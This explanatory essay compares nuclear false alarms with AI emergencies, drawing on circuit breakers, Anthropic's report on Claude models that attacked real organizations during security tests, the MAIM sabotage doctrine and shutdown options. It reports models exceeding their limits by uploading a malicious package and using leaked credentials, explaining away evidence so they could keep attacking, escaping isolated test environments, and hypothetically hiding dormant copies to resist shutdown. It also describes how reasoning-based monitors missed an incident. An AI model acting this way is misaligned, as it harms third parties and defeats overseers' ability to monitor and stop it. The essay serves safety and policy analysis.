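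Engineers know which reactor temperatures are dangerous, but no instrument measures whether an AI system is out of control. A company can still automate responses to narrower warning signs. For example, if a test machine that should be offline contacts an outside address, something has gone wrong whatever the AI is doing, and software can cut the connection before anyone works out what happened.

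If little depends on the system, such a stop is about as reversible as starting a bomber's engines. Pausing a model during a test wastes some computing time, but pausing one that hospitals or factories rely on could do harm that outlasts the pause. The case for an automatic stop therefore weakens as customers build their work around a system. Gruetzemacher also proposes restarting stopped systems in a "safe mode" so that engineers can examine them before returning them to normal use.

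### A real network taken for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests as "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions described a fictional scenario with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet.

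Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, registering an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploading a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it had reached a full replica. It stopped once it realized its mistake. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abort its task.

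Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for simulated ones. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and calls its conduct reckless. The company found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide their actions or had pursued goals beyond their task.

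In November 1979 the opposite confusion occurred, when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. Both errors began with an unintended connection between a test and the outside world. NORAD's lasting remedy was a separate test facility, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents too. But isolation is harder to guarantee with AI because a model, unlike a reel of simulated data, can try to escape. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic noted in July.

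The officers in 1979 also handled contrary evidence much better than the models did. They quickly noticed that the display did not match the sensor data, while Mythos 5 explained away signs that its targets were real and kept working. One difference is that the officers had strong reason to hope the warning was false, while the model could finish its task only by continuing.

An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that AI companies should separate assessment from response, as the United States does with missile warnings, so that whoever judges the evidence does not also have a mission to complete.

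Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably detected this kind of behavior. Another set, which examines a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same false explanation accompanied the attack and caused the monitor to miss it. A monitor that looked only at network connections would not have this weakness.

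Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person would have had time to answer an alarm, but no alarm stopped the models. Anthropic identified the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts afterward, and that search missed the fourth, which dated from January. An automatic block would have been sensible here because the only loss from a false alarm would have been a test run.

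The models' own restraint would have been a poor substitute. When researchers reran the internal model from various points in its transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it stopped partly by luck, just as Petrov happened to be on duty in 1983. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

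### Cutting off networks and computing

A company can stop its own system without asking anyone. If copies are running on other people's computers, somebody has to interfere with equipment that the public uses. Gruetzemacher sorts the possible measures into three classes by severity:

- **Class 0** measures disrupt at most one data center.
- **Class 1** measures shut down groups of computers, cloud regions or parts of the network.
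- **Class 2** measures shut down power and industrial production over wide areas. They would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

In adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate deliberately. Each step would be authorized by someone more senior than the last, and nobody would relax a step before verifying that the threat was gone. Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false positive would do so much harm.

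Gruetzemacher allows some exceptions. If an AI system had already crippled people's ability to respond, automatic breakers with extreme thresholds might be useful. Operators who could not reach the people in charge might also need instructions to shut down by default. The Soviet Perimeter system also responded to lost contact with the leadership, but only if there had been nuclear explosions as well. Lost contact alone is weak evidence of a rogue AI, since an ordinary outage or a human hacker could cause it.

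*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, perhaps including equipment in the data centers that were the main targets.

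A response to a suspected AI emergency could cause a nuclear emergency. Vermeer warns that, without communication beforehand, an operation abroad would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. Dual phenomenology would not prevent the mistake, because the sensors would be detecting real missiles.

Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI system might also use the numerical addresses directly. Vermeer considered specialized AI programs that would hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, but these remain speculative and could escape control themselves, so none of the options looked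 reliable.

The domain name option is slow, which weakens the case for automating it. If a shutdown takes a day to work, deciding in one minute instead of an hour gains very little, and officials can use the hour to check the alarm.

RAND has also studied how officials might decide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players favored preparing for Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if the attacker was a rogue AI. They saw little chance of doing both. In the second half of each exercise,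 set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems. Uncertainty about further attacks understandably made them favor more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones, so poor information could lead to stronger action rather than more caution. The attack was real in all four exercises, so the exercises could not show how officials would handle a false alarm.

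Chinese officials would need their own plans for any joint response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that these plans can build on China's emergency management system, which has had a unified framework since the early 2000s.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI, called for an international moratorium on its development. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes the passage.

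In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect states to fear that any rival close to building it might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, beginning with espionage and going as far as strikes on data centers. The prospect of sabotage should discourage everyone from racing ahead. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

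They do not always make clear whether they are predicting such sabotage or recommending it. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes the core of their argument as a forecast. Either way, MAIM resembles launch on warning in that governments would act on signs of a threat before it had done any harm.

Critics doubt that the signs would be good enough. One critique is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND assessment by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). According to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), the assessment warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. It also questioned whether the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a country would lose its AI program whether it gave in or was attacked.

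Jason Ross Arnold describes a hypothetical false alarm in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Officials in Washington then activate their sabotage plans, though Arnold mentions in passing that these may already be automatic. Analysts could also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms, which are harder to observe than chips or data centers.

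Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is a distinct, visible event, but AI improves gradually, and no single improvement clearly justifies an attack. A country can rebuild its data centers after a strike or train its models elsewhere. It may also have nuclear weapons, and they point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

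Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation, so it needs neither a force that survives a first strike nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates a risk of miscalculation even without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce this risk through communication, inspections and a known sequence of steps. They also name a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI had objected that such a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond, but they answer that most projections put it at months to years.

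If they are right about the timing, their answer is also an argument against a hair-trigger response, because governments with months to act can inspect a suspicious project, question the other side and wait for better intelligence. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to begin sabotage on early and doubtful signs, and MAIM would have much the same problem as launch on warning.

The reply about miscalculation is only partly convincing. Even without MAIM, states would fear a rival's AI, but prepared sabotage plans would give frightened officials something to do at once, much as procedures and exercises pushed American presidents toward an early launch. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Sabotage can stop a project whether or not its owners identify the saboteur. But if rivals had threatened sabotage and a data center then failed by accident, the host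 government would have to decide whether it had been attacked and by whom.

### When to act before checking

A simple rule shows how much evidence each response needs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *L* the loss from a real emergency if nobody responds, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the response would avert the whole loss, it makes sense to act at once only when

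*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

The left side is the expected loss that the response would avert, and the right side is the expected cost of a mistake. Suppose the alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real. Out of 100 such alarms, 99 would be false. If each false stop cost $1 million, a company that stopped its system every time would waste $99 million, so the one real emergency would have to cost more than that to justify always stopping. If each false response were a strike costing $100 billion, the emergency would have to cost more than $9.9 trillion.

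| Chance that the alarm is real | Loss that justifies a $1 million stop | Loss that justifies a $100 billion strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over $99 million | over $9.9 trillion |
| 10% | over $9 million | over $900 billion |
| 50% | over $1 million | over $100 billion |

If real emergencies are rare, Bayes' rule implies that *p* will be low for most alarms, even when the detector is good.

This version of the rule compares acting at once with ignoring the alarm. Usually there is a third choice, which is to check first. Suppose a check would settle the question, but a share *q* of the loss would become unavoidable in the meantime. Acting at once is then better than checking only when

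*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a tenth of the loss becomes unavoidable during the check (*q* = 0.1), the thresholds in the table are ten times as high. At a 1 percent chance, the loss must exceed $990 million to justify the stop and $99 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output, to justify the strike. If all of the loss becomes unavoidable during the check, *q* is 1 and the original figures apply. Much of the disagreement about fast responses is about the size of *q*.

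A mistaken strike could also do far more than $100 billion in damage, because it might start a nuclear war. That risk can be reason enough not to strike, even if superintelligence could end humanity. Suppose the war would be as bad as the AI disaster, and the strike has a chance *r* of starting it whether or not the alarm is real. Ignoring smaller harms, the strike makes sense only when *p* × (1 − *r*) is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*, which simplifies to *p* > *r*. If the alarm has a 1 percent chance of being real and the strike has a 2 percent chance of starting such a war, the government should not strike, however bad the two disasters would be.

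The rule applies only once an alarm has sounded. It does not count what the threat of a response deterred beforehand, though deterrence is a large part of the case for both MAIM and launch on warning. It also assumes that the response averts the whole loss. If a strike would avert only half of the loss, the loss would have to be twice as large to justify it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

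AI emergencies most resemble nuclear false alarms in the quality of the evidence. According to Somani and colleagues, detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking, and models may behave differently in a test than in use. NORAD's officers could compare satellite data with radar data, whereas a government might have little besides one company's reports about its own product.

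No one knows how often AI alarms are false. AI companies have no record comparable to NORAD's yearly counts of possible threats. Anthropic made a start when it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew of. But the search covered only Anthropic's models, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage. If Claude shared some blind spots with the models it was checking, it could have missed other incidents.

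Fake alarms are probably a greater danger with AI than with missiles. Faking a large missile attack would require deceiving both infrared satellites and radars, but a few planted files might be enough to suggest a rogue AI. Wildeford and Delaney expect that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. If a country's networks shut down automatically in response to such evidence, an enemy could forge it to trigger a shutdown.

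Other differences favor a faster response to AI. A ballistic missile's course does not change while officials confer, but an AI system might copy itself, hide or resist. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period after an escape when the system still depends on computers that people can identify. Missing that opportunity would make *q* large. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases, which would leave more time to check. Anthropic's incidents do not settle the question. The models worked for many hours without anyone stopping them, but each worked alone and did not try to conceal its actions.

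An AI system that resists shutdown would also make stops harder to reverse. Gruetzemacher imagines one that leaves dormant copies of itself on consumer devices and restarts when news reports show that a shutdown has ended. This scenario is speculative, but it illustrates a conflict in the design of circuit breakers. Restoring service quickly limits the disruption from a false alarm, but after a real emergency it might let the system return.

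Stopping an AI system can also prevent the harm, while launching missiles cannot stop warheads already in flight. An American president who waits for proof of a missile attack can still retaliate with submarines, but a government that waits for proof that an AI system is spreading may have no equally dependable option later.

Some RAND researchers want to make waiting safer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the systems AI depends on more resilient and preparing defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, much as a country that plans to ride out a nuclear attack protects its forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on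 the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war.

Resilience affects the cost rule in two ways. If essential services can withstand an AI attack for longer, less of the loss becomes unavoidable during a check, so *q* is smaller and waiting is more attractive. But backup power and secure supplies of food and medicine also reduce *C*, the harm from a mistaken shutdown, which Gruetzemacher expects would make officials more willing to order one. These effects favor opposite decisions, but both reduce the damage from a wrong choice.

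Unlike a missile launch, many AI shutdowns can be reversed. A company could automatically disconnect one system, then check the alarm before anyone considered a wider shutdown. Other countries would notice larger precautions, however, and a rival that saw American networks go dark might think the United States was preparing for a cyberwar. Officials could reduce that risk by announcing the shutdown in advance, as Norway did with its 1995 rocket launch, provided that the message reached the right people and did not depend on the networks being shut down.
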